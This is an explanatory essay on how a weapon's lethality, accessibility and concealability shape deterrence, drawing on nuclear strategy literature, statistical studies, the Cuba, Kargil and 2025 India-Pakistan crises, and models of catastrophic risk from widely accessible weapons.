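# How a Weapon's Lethality, Accessibility and Concealability Affect Deterrence

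## What deterrence requires

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to attack by making an attack look worse than restraint. The idea is old, but the systematic theory dates from the years after 1945, when scholars had to work out what atomic weapons meant for war between great powers. Later writers extended it to conventional war, then to terrorism, and most recently to cyberspace and artificial intelligence. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) divides this history into five waves. Deterrence, which aims to keep things as they are, differs from compellence, which uses threats to make an actor stop or undo something it has already begun.

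Much of deterrence theory developed around the nuclear bomb, which is extremely destructive, very hard to make, and difficult to deliver by missile or bomber without revealing its origin. Other weapons combine these qualities differently. One argument is that deterrence becomes less reliable as a weapon becomes deadlier, easier to obtain and harder to detect. Whether that is right depends on what deterrence requires and which of those requirements each property affects.

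### Punishment and denial

Countries can deter attacks by punishment or by denial, and many do some of both. Deterrence by punishment is the threat to retaliate even if the attack succeeds, as a country can do by keeping missile submarines at sea. Deterrence by denial relies on defences that make an attack unlikely to succeed, such as a stockpile of anthrax vaccine that would reduce the number of people killed by a release of spores.

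Punishment and denial fail under different conditions. Denial can work even if the defender does not know who attacked or is unwilling to kill people in return. It can also work on an attacker with nothing to lose, provided that the attacker cares about success. But it requires a good enough defence, which may not exist for some weapons. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, an article on the security implications of biological warfare, Koblentz (2003) contrasts biological weapons, against which vaccines and drugs offer some protection, with nuclear weapons, against whose effects he sees no effective defence. Where there is no effective defence, deterrence has to rely entirely on the threat of retaliation.

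Mutual assured destruction is the extreme case of deterrence by punishment. If two opposing countries each have nuclear weapons that can survive the other's initial strike, each holds back from a large-scale attack because retaliation would be near-certain and devastating. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates the influence of mutual assured destruction on great-power conflict to the late 1950s.

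### When a threat of punishment works

A threat of punishment can fail in several ways, one of which is that the attacker doesn't know about it. Lonergan lists clear communication among the requirements for deterrence set out by Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War deterrence theory. The attacker must understand which act would cross a red line and bring retaliation, and must know that the victim has the means to retaliate. A secret capability therefore deters nobody. Iraq's reserve of chemical and biological missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, for example, remained unknown to Israel and the United States until 1995, by Koblentz's account.

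The attacker must also value something the victim can destroy or take away. A government normally has cities, armies and its own hold on power to lose. A small group whose members expect to die in the attack has much less to lose. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist whom Koblentz quotes, describes actors who do not feel the punishment, actors who will accept it to achieve their goal, and actors who fail to see it coming. Only the last kind would respond to a clearer threat.

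The victim must also be able to retaliate after absorbing the attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, gives the example of the B-17 bombers that the United States stationed in the Philippines in 1941 to deter Japan. The aircraft were lined up for take-off, where a surprise attack could easily destroy them, and Japan struck them on the ground. The bombers failed to deter Japan, and their vulnerability gave it a reason to strike first.

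The ability to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who doubts that the victim would use it. An attacker may doubt this because retaliation is costly, may invite a further attack, and does not bring back the dead. A threat is credible to the degree that the attacker believes the victim would carry it out. Governments try to make their threats more credible with what Lonergan calls costly signals of capability and resolve, which are steps a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing.

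Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence, and soon enough, to act on it. Lonergan's summary of Schelling does not include it, perhaps because Cold War planners could mostly take it for granted. Early warning systems could track the bombers and missiles that would have carried the weapons. Planners cannot assume they would be able to attribute an attack with germs or malicious software.

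Schelling's list also includes reassurance. The actor being deterred must believe that the other side will leave it alone if it holds back. If it expects punishment either way, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

Deterrence requires the attacker to believe that all of these conditions hold. A victim may have forces that would survive an attack, a firm intention to use them and the forensic ability to identify the attacker, and still be attacked by someone who misjudges one of the three.

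### Lethality, accessibility and concealability

Lethality is how much death and destruction one use of a weapon can cause. Accessibility is how many actors can obtain and use it, given its cost, materials and the skill it requires. Concealability is how easily an actor can hide an arsenal, a weapons programme or its responsibility for an attack.

Lethality and accessibility are easy to confuse. Koblentz cites a 1969 United Nations study that estimated the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. He notes that the method behind the figures is unknown. Even if the figures were exact, they would combine lethality with accessibility. They make nuclear weapons look cheaper than conventional ones, yet *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019)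 counts only nine states that possess nuclear weapons. A low cost per casualty does little to help a group that cannot afford the first bomb or obtain the material to build it.

Concealment can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on what is hidden. A hidden arsenal is one that an enemy may know exists but cannot locate, such as submarines in the deep ocean or mobile launchers in a forest, and hiding it protects its owner's ability to retaliate. *AI and ISR*, an essay on artificial intelligence and military surveillance, describes concealment as a cheaper protection than burying missiles under concrete and steel, and in many ways a more powerful one. A hidden programme is a weapons-building effort that rivals cannot see or cannot tell apart from civilian work. Rivals are then unsure who will have which weapons, and may be tempted into a preventive attack, one meant to stop a rival from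 acquiring a capability. A hidden attacker escapes retaliation because the victim cannot establish who struck.

It also matters who holds the weapon, because using a weapon to deter an enemy is a different problem from deterring an enemy from using one. Greater lethality makes the victim's retaliation more painful, but it may also make a surprise attack more rewarding for the attacker or destroy the forces meant to retaliate.

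### An illustrative inequality

A simple inequality helps to keep these effects apart. Deterrence holds when

G + f·D < s·a·r·R

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| G | gain from attacking | 10 |
| f | chance that the other side strikes first if one waits | 0.05 |
| D | damage that such a strike would do | 100 |
| s | chance that the victim's forces survive the attack | 0.9 |
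| a | chance that the victim attributes the attack correctly | 0.95 |
| r | chance that the victim then retaliates | 0.8 |
| R | damage that retaliation does to the attacker | 100 |

A would-be attacker can attack or wait. If it attacks, it gains G but risks retaliation, which comes only if the victim's forces survive and the victim identifies the attacker and decides to respond, so the expected result is G − s·a·r·R. If it waits, it gains nothing and has a chance f of losing D, so the expected result is −f·D. Waiting is better when −f·D is greater than G − s·a·r·R, which rearranges to the inequality above.

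With the values in the table, the left side is 10 + 0.05 × 100, or 15, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 100, or 68.4, so deterrence holds by a wide margin. If only attribution got worse, a would have to fall to about 0.21 before deterrence failed. But because the three probabilities multiply, moderate drops in all of them can do as much harm as a large drop in one. If s, a and r declined together, deterrence would fail once each reached about 0.53, even though the victim would still have a better than even chance of keeping its forces, of identifying the attacker, and of responding if it did.

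This is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not an established model of deterrence. It rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

The most important assumption is that the attacker calculates. It must estimate each term, weigh the terms on a common scale and act on the result. The inequality uses the attacker's own estimates, which may be badly wrong. It also treats the attacker as indifferent to risk, so that a 10% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. It therefore doesn't fit leaders who would gamble everything to avoid a small but certain defeat. It also doesn't fit a group that welcomes retaliation, because such a group doesn't count R as a loss.

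The inequality also assumes that attacking removes the threat of an enemy first strike, so all of f·D counts as a benefit of attacking. But the victim's forces have a 0.9 chance of surviving, and an enemy with surviving forces is still dangerous. The inequality counts that danger only as retaliation, on the right side, so it probably overstates the temptation to attack when s is high. It is more accurate when an attack could disarm the other side.

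Each chance is also conditional on the earlier ones, so a is the chance of attribution given that forces survive, and r is the chance of retaliation given both survival and attribution. The inequality treats retaliation as all or nothing, with no allowance for a victim that keeps a tenth of its missiles. It also describes only one attacker and one victim. Accessibility increases the number of actors who might attack, which no single symbol captures, so one has to apply the inequality to each actor separately, with different values each time.

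Denial works by lowering G. If G means the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the cost of mounting the attack, then better defences reduce it and can push it below zero. This hardly matters in the worked case, because the expected retaliation is so large, but it matters a great deal when a is close to zero, because the right side is then also close to zero and almost any positive gain is enough to justify an attack. Reassurance works by lowering f. An actor that expects to suffer a first strike however well it behaves has a high f, and so has less to lose by going first.

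### Where the argument comes from

A weapon that works by surprise is a poor deterrent because it gives an opponent little warning. This part of the argument is much older than the weapons it now concerns. Koblentz repeats a nineteenth-century newspaper comment, revived by the political scientist Robert Jervis in 1978, that knives, dirks and sword canes were useless for defence and fit only for attack.

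Bostrom defines one kind of civilisational vulnerability as a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that devastation becomes extremely likely under present political conditions, which he describes as limited policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives. The more damage a single incident does, the less easy it has to be to cause one. His best-known example is an imagined world of "easy nukes". He worries here about people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, and the remedies he discusses are preventive policing and global governance. His concern is therefore more about weapons reaching people whom deterrence never restrained than about deterrence growing weaker. His definition does not include concealment, and in his separate case of a "safe first strike" the danger comes partly from submarines becoming too easy to find.

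The argument about secrecy comes from Koblentz. A state whose germ weapons depend on surprise cannot describe them to an enemy without helping that enemy prepare, so it struggles to make a credible threat with them. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous also has little reason to fear retaliation. Koblentz adds that wider access raises the risk of a weapon reaching someone indifferent to the consequences, and he accepts that a biological attack could, under the right conditions, kill as many people as a nuclear device. His article therefore covers all three properties, but only for biological weapons. It gives lethality a smaller role than the general argument does, claiming only that lethality is not enough to make a weapon a good deterrent, not that it weakens deterrence. Howard (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons are the Only Weapons Suitable for Strategic Deterrence by Punishment*, reaches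 a similar conclusion, as the title suggests.

Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed weapons that are both lethal and cheap. Felix Choussat's *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that AI could help design such weapons while AI itself keeps getting cheaper, which would spread the means of mass destruction unless governments intervened first. Some of the examples involve concealment, such as insect-sized drones smuggled into a city, but the argument does not depend on it. Choussat has elsewhere called Bostrom's hypothesis "likely correct". A blog brief by CWPS (2025) argues, as separate points, that systems that favour the attacker undermine the logic of mutual assured destruction and that non-state actors are gaining tools that only states once had.

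The three-part argument is best understood as a combination of these strands rather than one author's thesis, though a literature this large may well contain a fuller statement of it.

The opposing view, known as the nuclear revolution thesis, is that very destructive weapons make war less likely because no gain could be worth the retaliation. Koblentz is responding to Susan Martin, who extended the thesis to biological weapons, arguing that they allow even small states to deter threats to their vital interests.

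## How lethality affects deterrence

The nuclear revolution thesis rests on what leaders can foresee. A government that starts a conventional war can hope to win with tolerable losses, but one that starts an all-out nuclear war against an enemy able to retaliate can be almost certain of losing its own cities. The political scientist Joseph Nye calls this the "crystal ball" effect, and Gerchicoff's *Restraining Kargil* uses the phrase to explain why nuclear weapons strengthen deterrence.

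In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis attributes the caution of the Cold War superpowers to three features of nuclear war. It would be enormously destructive, neither side would escape the destruction, and it could all happen within days or even hours. He considers a country to have won a war if it ends up better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Britain and France came out of the Second World War weaker than they went in, but they still won by this definition because a Nazi victory would have been worse. Jervis thinks no country could win an all-out nuclear war in this sense.

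Speed matters because leaders in a slow war can open negotiations once their losses become intolerable, and a nuclear war might not leave them time. A crisis might also escalate even though neither side wants it to. Because of this risk, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", a threat that no sane leader would carry out on purpose can still restrain an enemy. If the possible loss is large enough, even a small chance of it will deter. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) adds that Jervis drew on prospect theory, which holds that losses usually hurt more than equal gains please. Leaders would then weigh the loss of their own cities even more heavily against any prize.

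In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller argued that the great powers would have stayed at peace after 1945 without nuclear weapons, because modern conventional war was already terrible enough to deter them. He wrote that a jump from the fiftieth floor is more frightening than one from the fifth, but people who enjoy life avoid both. Jervis replied that most people in the defeated Axis countries survived the Second World War and many later prospered, which they could not count on after a nuclear war. He also thought that governments without nuclear weapons would keep looking for a quick victory with few losses, like Germany's in 1939–40. But he accepted much of Mueller's wider point that the likely gains from war between rich modern states had become small. Some of the peace may therefore come from a low G rather than a high R.

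Governments have not always acted as if they believed the thesis. Nina Tannenwald, a contributor to Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's later book, points out that American presidents kept seeking missile defences and nuclear superiority, which the thesis implies are worth little once both sides can retaliate. In the same collection, Austin Long argues that the Soviet Union felt deeply insecure in the 1980s, despite having tens of thousands of warheads, partly because the ability to retaliate was less permanent than Jervis had assumed. This evidence weakens the thesis's explanation of arms competition more than its explanation of why the superpowers never fought.

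### How a deadlier weapon can weaken deterrence

A threat can be too terrible to be believed when the stakes are small. A leader might credibly threaten nuclear retaliation to save the capital, but hardly to save a border post, since the enemy could answer in kind. Even a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally's capital may not be credible. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recall in *Out of the Loop* that the French president Charles de Gaulle doubted whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them, as when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

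Between two nuclear-armed rivals, this problem leads to the stability–instability paradox, an idea that the political scientist Glenn Snyder developed in 1965. The more confident both sides are that a fight will not turn nuclear, the safer they feel in fighting with conventional weapons. Charles Glaser, also in the roundtable that Gavin introduced, stresses that the paradox implies only that nuclear-armed rivals will fight more when the nuclear balance is stable than when it is shaky, not that they will fight more than they would without nuclear weapons. He also agrees with Jervis that the chance of escalation never falls to zero, so nuclear weapons deter smaller wars to some degree even when the balance is very stable.

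Governments can try to make a terrible threat more believable by giving up some control over it. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that monitored its territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If the system detected them and had also lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz presented British members of parliament and two samples of the British public with a hypothetical crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO to stay out. They found some evidence, though not consistent across the three groups, that nuclear threats were more credible or more effective when a machine would carry them out. However, a machine might also carry out a threat by mistake.

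Greater lethality can also increase the fear of being struck first. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in an unpublished draft, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, model this as a game between two states. If one state could destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, it would be tempted to do so once a conventional war began. The weaker state knows this, and although it badly wants to avoid a nuclear war, it would rather launch its weapons than lose them on the ground. The stronger state can foresee that, which gives it another reason to strike first.

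In their model, both states foresee where a conventional war would lead, so they avoid starting one. The fear that makes a small war more likely to turn nuclear therefore makes that war less likely to start. Their paper acknowledges that other models give the opposite result. If nuclear war can happen by chance, the danger may restrain the stronger side and so encourage the weaker one to attack.

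Finally, a deadlier weapon causes greater losses when deterrence fails, which makes relying on deterrence more dangerous even if failure becomes no more likely. For example, if a threat prevents nine out of ten equally deadly wars but makes the tenth a hundred times as deadly, ten times as many people die in total.

### When more lethality helps

The inequality G + f·D < s·a·r·R shows when the restraining effect of lethality outweighs the fear of being struck first. If both sides hold the same weapon, one can assume that D, the damage from an enemy first strike, equals R, the damage from retaliation. Replacing R with D and moving f·D to the right-hand side gives

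G < D(s·a·r − f)

Lethality multiplies the bracketed term. If s·a·r is greater than f, retaliation against an attacker is more likely than a first strike against a state that waits, so a deadlier weapon strengthens deterrence. If s·a·r is less than f, waiting is more dangerous than attacking, and a deadlier weapon weakens deterrence. The table shows both cases with invented numbers, setting G to 10 and a·r to 0.76. The margin is the right-hand side minus G, and deterrence fails when the margin is negative.

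| Case | s | f | s·a·r − f | Margin when D = 100 | Margin when D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces likely to survive, little fear of a first strike | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.634 | 53.4 | 116.8 |
| Forces unlikely to survive, great fear of a first strike | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.272 | −37.2 | −64.4 |

In the safer case, D must still be larger than about 16 for deterrence to hold, so a weapon that is too weak would fail to deter. In the more dangerous case, no amount of lethality is enough to deter an attack. Attacking looks better than waiting even if there is nothing to gain from it, because the attacker is only trying to avoid being hit first.

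These results assume that the probabilities stay the same as D rises. The problem of small stakes gives good reason to doubt this. Suppose that doubling D to 200 in the safer case halves the chance of retaliation, r, from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected damage from retaliation then stays at 68.4, but the expected damage from a first strike rises from 5 to 10, so the margin shrinks from 53.4 to 48.4. If r fell to 0.1 instead, deterrence would fail.

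But r may not keep falling. If accidents and loss of control keep r at 0.1 however lethal the weapon becomes, deterrence returns once D exceeds about 282. This is a simple version of the nuclear revolution argument that even a small chance of retaliation deters if the damage would be great enough. The argument holds here only because the overall chance of suffering retaliation, about 0.086, is higher than the 0.05 chance of being struck first.

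### What the statistics show

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) provides the best-known statistical support for the thesis. It compared the conflict records of pairs of states and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both states had nuclear weapons, but that such pairs took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars were more likely. These results seemed to confirm both the nuclear revolution and the stability–instability paradox.

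In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) disputed claims that pairs of nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight a war but more prone to low-level conflict. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Bell and Miller (2013) explained in an article about their reanalysis that a computational error had inflated the effect several million times over. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war. They also found that these pairs were no more prone to low-level conflict, after accounting for how much they had fought before getting the bomb.

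Failing to find a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. Wars between states are rare, and few pairs of states both have nuclear weapons. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 such pairs between 1954 and 2010, compared with 13,813 pairs in which neither state had them. With so few nuclear pairs, a study could easily miss a real reduction in the risk of war. Bell and Miller themselves allow that nuclear weapons may deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, a later reanalysis of their data, reports that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the targets of military disputes.

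Estimates of how nuclear weapons affect conflict depend heavily on which pairs of countries are compared. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, which runs from 0 to 6, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. This gap doesn't show that nuclear weapons cause conflict, because the non-nuclear group consists largely of pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. The nuclear group includes allies such as Britain and France, and 25 of its 44 pairs had no conflict.

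For each of three rivalries, Bailo and Goldsmith built a comparison from a weighted mix of other pairs of states that matched the rivalry's record of conflict before both sides had nuclear weapons. They then checked whether the real rivals had more conflict than the mix afterwards. India and Pakistan did, but China and India did not, nor did North Korea and the United States.

One explanation they consider comes from a model by the political scientist Robert Powell. In this model, using more conventional force improves a state's chances in a limited war but also raises the risk of a nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the dispute can exploit this, because its stronger enemy is afraid to use its full strength. That fits Pakistan's position over Kashmir. It should also fit North Korea's position against the United States, but they found no such increase there, though they had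 little data on that case.

All of these studies test whether having nuclear weapons makes states fight more or less. Kroenig and Trager instead tested the relative claim that Glaser describes. They looked only at pairs of nuclear-armed states, which had 46 militarised disputes (anything from a threat of force to war) between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's territory. Disputes were more than ten times as likely in stable pairs as in unstable ones, a 950% increase. They argue that this is not simply because states expecting trouble build missiles that can reach each other. However, the estimated size of the effect is unreliable because there were so few disputes and the measure of stability is crude.

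*Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) found that states with an assured ability to retaliate tended to prevail in nuclear crises, but found too little evidence to conclude that having the larger arsenal helped. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises, but we would expect this result if s mattered more than further increases in R.

### Cuba, Kargil and May 2025

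Case studies can show what leaders feared, which the statistics cannot. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey. Jervis reads this as a compromise in which President Kennedy chose not to push as hard as he could. According to the account Jervis quotes, Kennedy feared human error more than the Soviet leader's intentions. When he learned that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word."

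The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that fear of escalation restrains leaders once a crisis has begun, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons prevent crises, since the Soviet Union sent the missiles even though the United States had nuclear weapons.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war the next year. Pakistani forces had moved into positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India drove them back without crossing the line. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* describes it as one of only two times by then that the forces of two nuclear-armed states had fought each other. The other was the Soviet–Chinese border conflict of 1969.

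Scholars disagree about why India held back at Kargil. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief of the time, who said that the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly attributes India's restraint to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Bailo and Goldsmith, who compare the two explanations, doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter. Kargil therefore shows that two nuclear-armed states can fight a limited war, but it does not show that nuclear weapons caused the war or kept it limited.

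The fighting in 2025 went further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack and on 7 May struck targets across the international border, well beyond the disputed territory. The two countries then exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire in what *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor* (Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff, 2026) calls an 88-hour war. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a report by the think tank BASIC, ranks it as their most severe confrontation since 1971, while *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) ranks it as the worst violence since Kargil. Each country had about 170 nuclear weapons, according to an estimate cited in the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan*.

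BASIC argues that the fighting ended because each side was confident that the other would neither force it into a humiliating defeat nor use nuclear weapons. This confidence rested on their shared fear of nuclear war. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* also concludes that nuclear weapons strongly influenced how both sides behaved, but it expects future crises to become more severe. In line with the stability–instability paradox, fear of nuclear war seems to have kept the fighting limited, and confidence that it would stay limited seems to have made it easier to start.

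India and Pakistan fought full-scale wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971. They have not fought one since they both acquired nuclear weapons, which Bailo and Goldsmith date to 1990. But they had already gone almost two decades without such a war by then, so nuclear weapons may not be why they have avoided one since.

### The nuclear taboo and luck

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also refrained in Vietnam, against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons. Tannenwald attributes much of the restraint to a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using the weapons is illegitimate and would bring terrible consequences. Some of those consequences, such as sanctions or lasting damage to a country's reputation, are punishments, so the taboo overlaps with deterrence. It differs most from deterrence when leaders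 hold back because they think using the weapons would be wrong.

It is unclear how strong the nuclear taboo is. Surveys by Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in the United States, Britain, France and Israel found that most people would support a nuclear strike if it were the most effective option, although support fell when many civilians would die. Leaders have also seriously considered using nuclear weapons. The taboo probably helps to explain restraint against weaker enemies, but no nuclear-armed state has had to choose between using its arsenal and being destroyed, so one cannot assume that the taboo would hold in that situation.

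The other rival explanation is luck. The U-2 that strayed over Soviet territory could have led Soviet commanders to think an attack was coming. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. It is hard to know how close either incident came to causing a war, because other people would still have had to make further mistakes. But in both cases the danger came from error, which the threat of retaliation does little to prevent.

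The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 does not show whether deterrence is very safe or fails about once a century. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in every year since then, there would still have been a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The yearly risk would have had to be about 3.8% for that chance to fall to 5%. This calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, although 1962 was plainly more dangerous than most.

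Luck and deterrence also overlap as explanations. The threat that leaves something to chance works only if leaders believe that things could go wrong, and Kennedy was cautious partly because he had just seen how easily they could. If the risk that restrains leaders is real, things will sometimes go wrong.

### The probability of failure and the expected harm

Whether a deadlier weapon makes the world safer depends on both the chance that deterrence fails and the damage a failure would do. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. If a weapon makes war ten times less likely, expected deaths fall only if a war with it would kill fewer than ten times as many people as a war without it.

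Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rivals have a 2% chance each year of a conventional war that would kill 20 million people. If both acquire nuclear weapons, the yearly chance of war falls to 0.5%, but a war would kill 200 million. War is then a quarter as likely, but expected deaths rise from 400,000 to 1 million a year. The chance of getting through fifty years without a war also rises, from about 36% to 78%, so most people who lived through those years would see only that the weapons had kept the peace.

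## How accessibility affects deterrence

When a weapon becomes easier to obtain, more actors will have it, and each adds some chance of an attack that no threat would prevent. The new holders may also be harder to deter than the existing ones, because some may have no territory to strike back at or may not mind dying. These effects usually occur together, but who holds the weapon can matter much more than how many do.

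To isolate the effect of numbers, suppose that each of n actors has the same chance q of attacking in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one actor holds back is 1 − q, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

The table uses an invented q of 0.001, or one attack per actor every thousand years on average.

| Number of actors (n) | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Average number of attacks a year |
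|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10 |

Deterrence is equally reliable for every actor in the table, but it would have to become more reliable as the number of actors grows to keep the overall risk from rising. With 10,000 actors, q would have to fall below one in a million to keep the yearly risk at 0.9%.

The yearly risk depends on which actors have access to the weapon as well as how many. With nine states that each have a q of 0.001, the risk is 0.9%. Ten more such states would raise it to 1.9%, while adding ten groups with a q of 0.05 instead would raise it to about 41%. These groups have a small R in the inequality from the first section because they would lose little that they value if someone retaliated.

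The average q doesn't show whether such groups exist. If a thousand actors each have a q of 0.001, the chance of an attack is 63%. If one of them is certain to attack and the other 999 never will, the average q is still 0.001, but the chance of an attack is 100%.

### Problems with the formula

Nobody knows q, the yearly chance that a given holder uses its weapon. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for roughly 500 state-years without using it in war. If q were 0.6%, there would still be a 5% chance of such a record, so the record is compatible with any q from zero to about 0.6%. For 100 nuclear states, that range puts the yearly risk that at least one uses the bomb between zero and 45%. The record can't be used to estimate q for a terrorist group.

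Much of the near-certainty in the table also comes from treating q as known to be 0.001, when that figure is a guess. Suppose instead that q is equally likely to be 0.002 for everyone or zero for everyone. The average is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 actors attacks falls from nearly 100% to about 50%.

Actors also influence each other. A crisis can push several states towards war at once, and one attack may inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown that stops them. If 100 actors each have a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of any attack is 9.5% if they act independently. In the extreme case where they always act together, it is only 0.1%, but all 100 would then attack.

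The number of pairs of states that could fight a nuclear war grows faster than the number of nuclear powers. Nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs, and eighteen form 153. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, as Britain and France have none today.

Finally, newcomers may differ from earlier holders. The first states to build the bomb were large or rich and had established governments. One can't assume q would be the same for a state with an unstable government, let alone for a sect.

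### "Easy nukes" and the apocalyptic residual

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long, because he would have had to explain it to other physicists to persuade them not to publish. A ban on nuclear research would have made people wonder why, and governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities and the authorities execute anyone who has the forbidden materials. In the other version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one.

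The danger of an accessible weapon comes from what Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He argues that for almost any act, a large enough population will include someone who wants to do it, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He also mentions extortion, but the threat of punishment might still deter an extortionist, who wants to live to collect the money. It would not deter someone who wants to see what happens and doesn't care about the consequences.

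How accessible a weapon can be before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage one attack does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities might well survive. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

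Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or an economic collapse of comparable severity. Attackers would need about 12,000 attacks to reach that death toll with a weapon that kills 100,000 people each time, but only one with a weapon that kills 2 billion. So the more lethal a weapon is, the fewer holders the world can tolerate. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether a weapon that could kill 2 billion people will ever exist.

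### Sotos's model of civilisation's lifetime

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts numbers on a similar fear. In his model, E actors each control a means of ending civilisation, and each has a yearly probability P of setting it off, on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(Ey)

This applies the reasoning behind the many-actors formula over time. When P is small, civilisation's median lifetime, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having ended, is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Multiplying the number of actors by ten therefore reduces the median lifetime by about 90%.

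| Actors (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035 | about 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.7 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 700 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | about 700 years |

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology could raise it, he counted the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of them on at least five articles. He thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. Even with a P of one in 10 million, civilisation would then have a 1% chance of ending within about ten years. If E grew by 1% a year, a median lifetime for civilisation of 600 years would fall to about 190.

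The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are weak. Sotos gives no measurement of P. E should include only actors who can both make the weapon and deliver it well enough to end civilisation, but writing genetics papers is poor evidence of either ability. Sotos himself says far fewer people engineer organisms than his count suggests. The model also assumes that an attack never fails.

He argues that his results are a best case because the lifetime would be shorter if P varied around its average. That is true if some actors are more dangerous than others, as in the example of the 999 and the one. But if P is unknown and the same for everyone, the uncertainty raises the expected chance of survival, as it did with q.

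Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper in which everybody can attack, but an attack kills about half of the population instead of ending civilisation. With 10 billion people, each with a one in 10 million chance of attacking per year, extinction took 8,000 years on average. That rate implies about a thousand attacks in the first year. Humanity presumably lasts so long in the model only because each attack also kills potential attackers, so the result is hardly reassuring.

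### Is it getting easier for small groups to kill?

In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies to Bostrom and to people in the technology industry who cite guns, bombs, germs, aircraft and computer hacking as evidence that the world is already moving towards "easy nukes". Hanson has not seen a data series that shows small groups doing more damage over time by any of these means. He also worries that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy, and that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of the stronger government he considers as a remedy.

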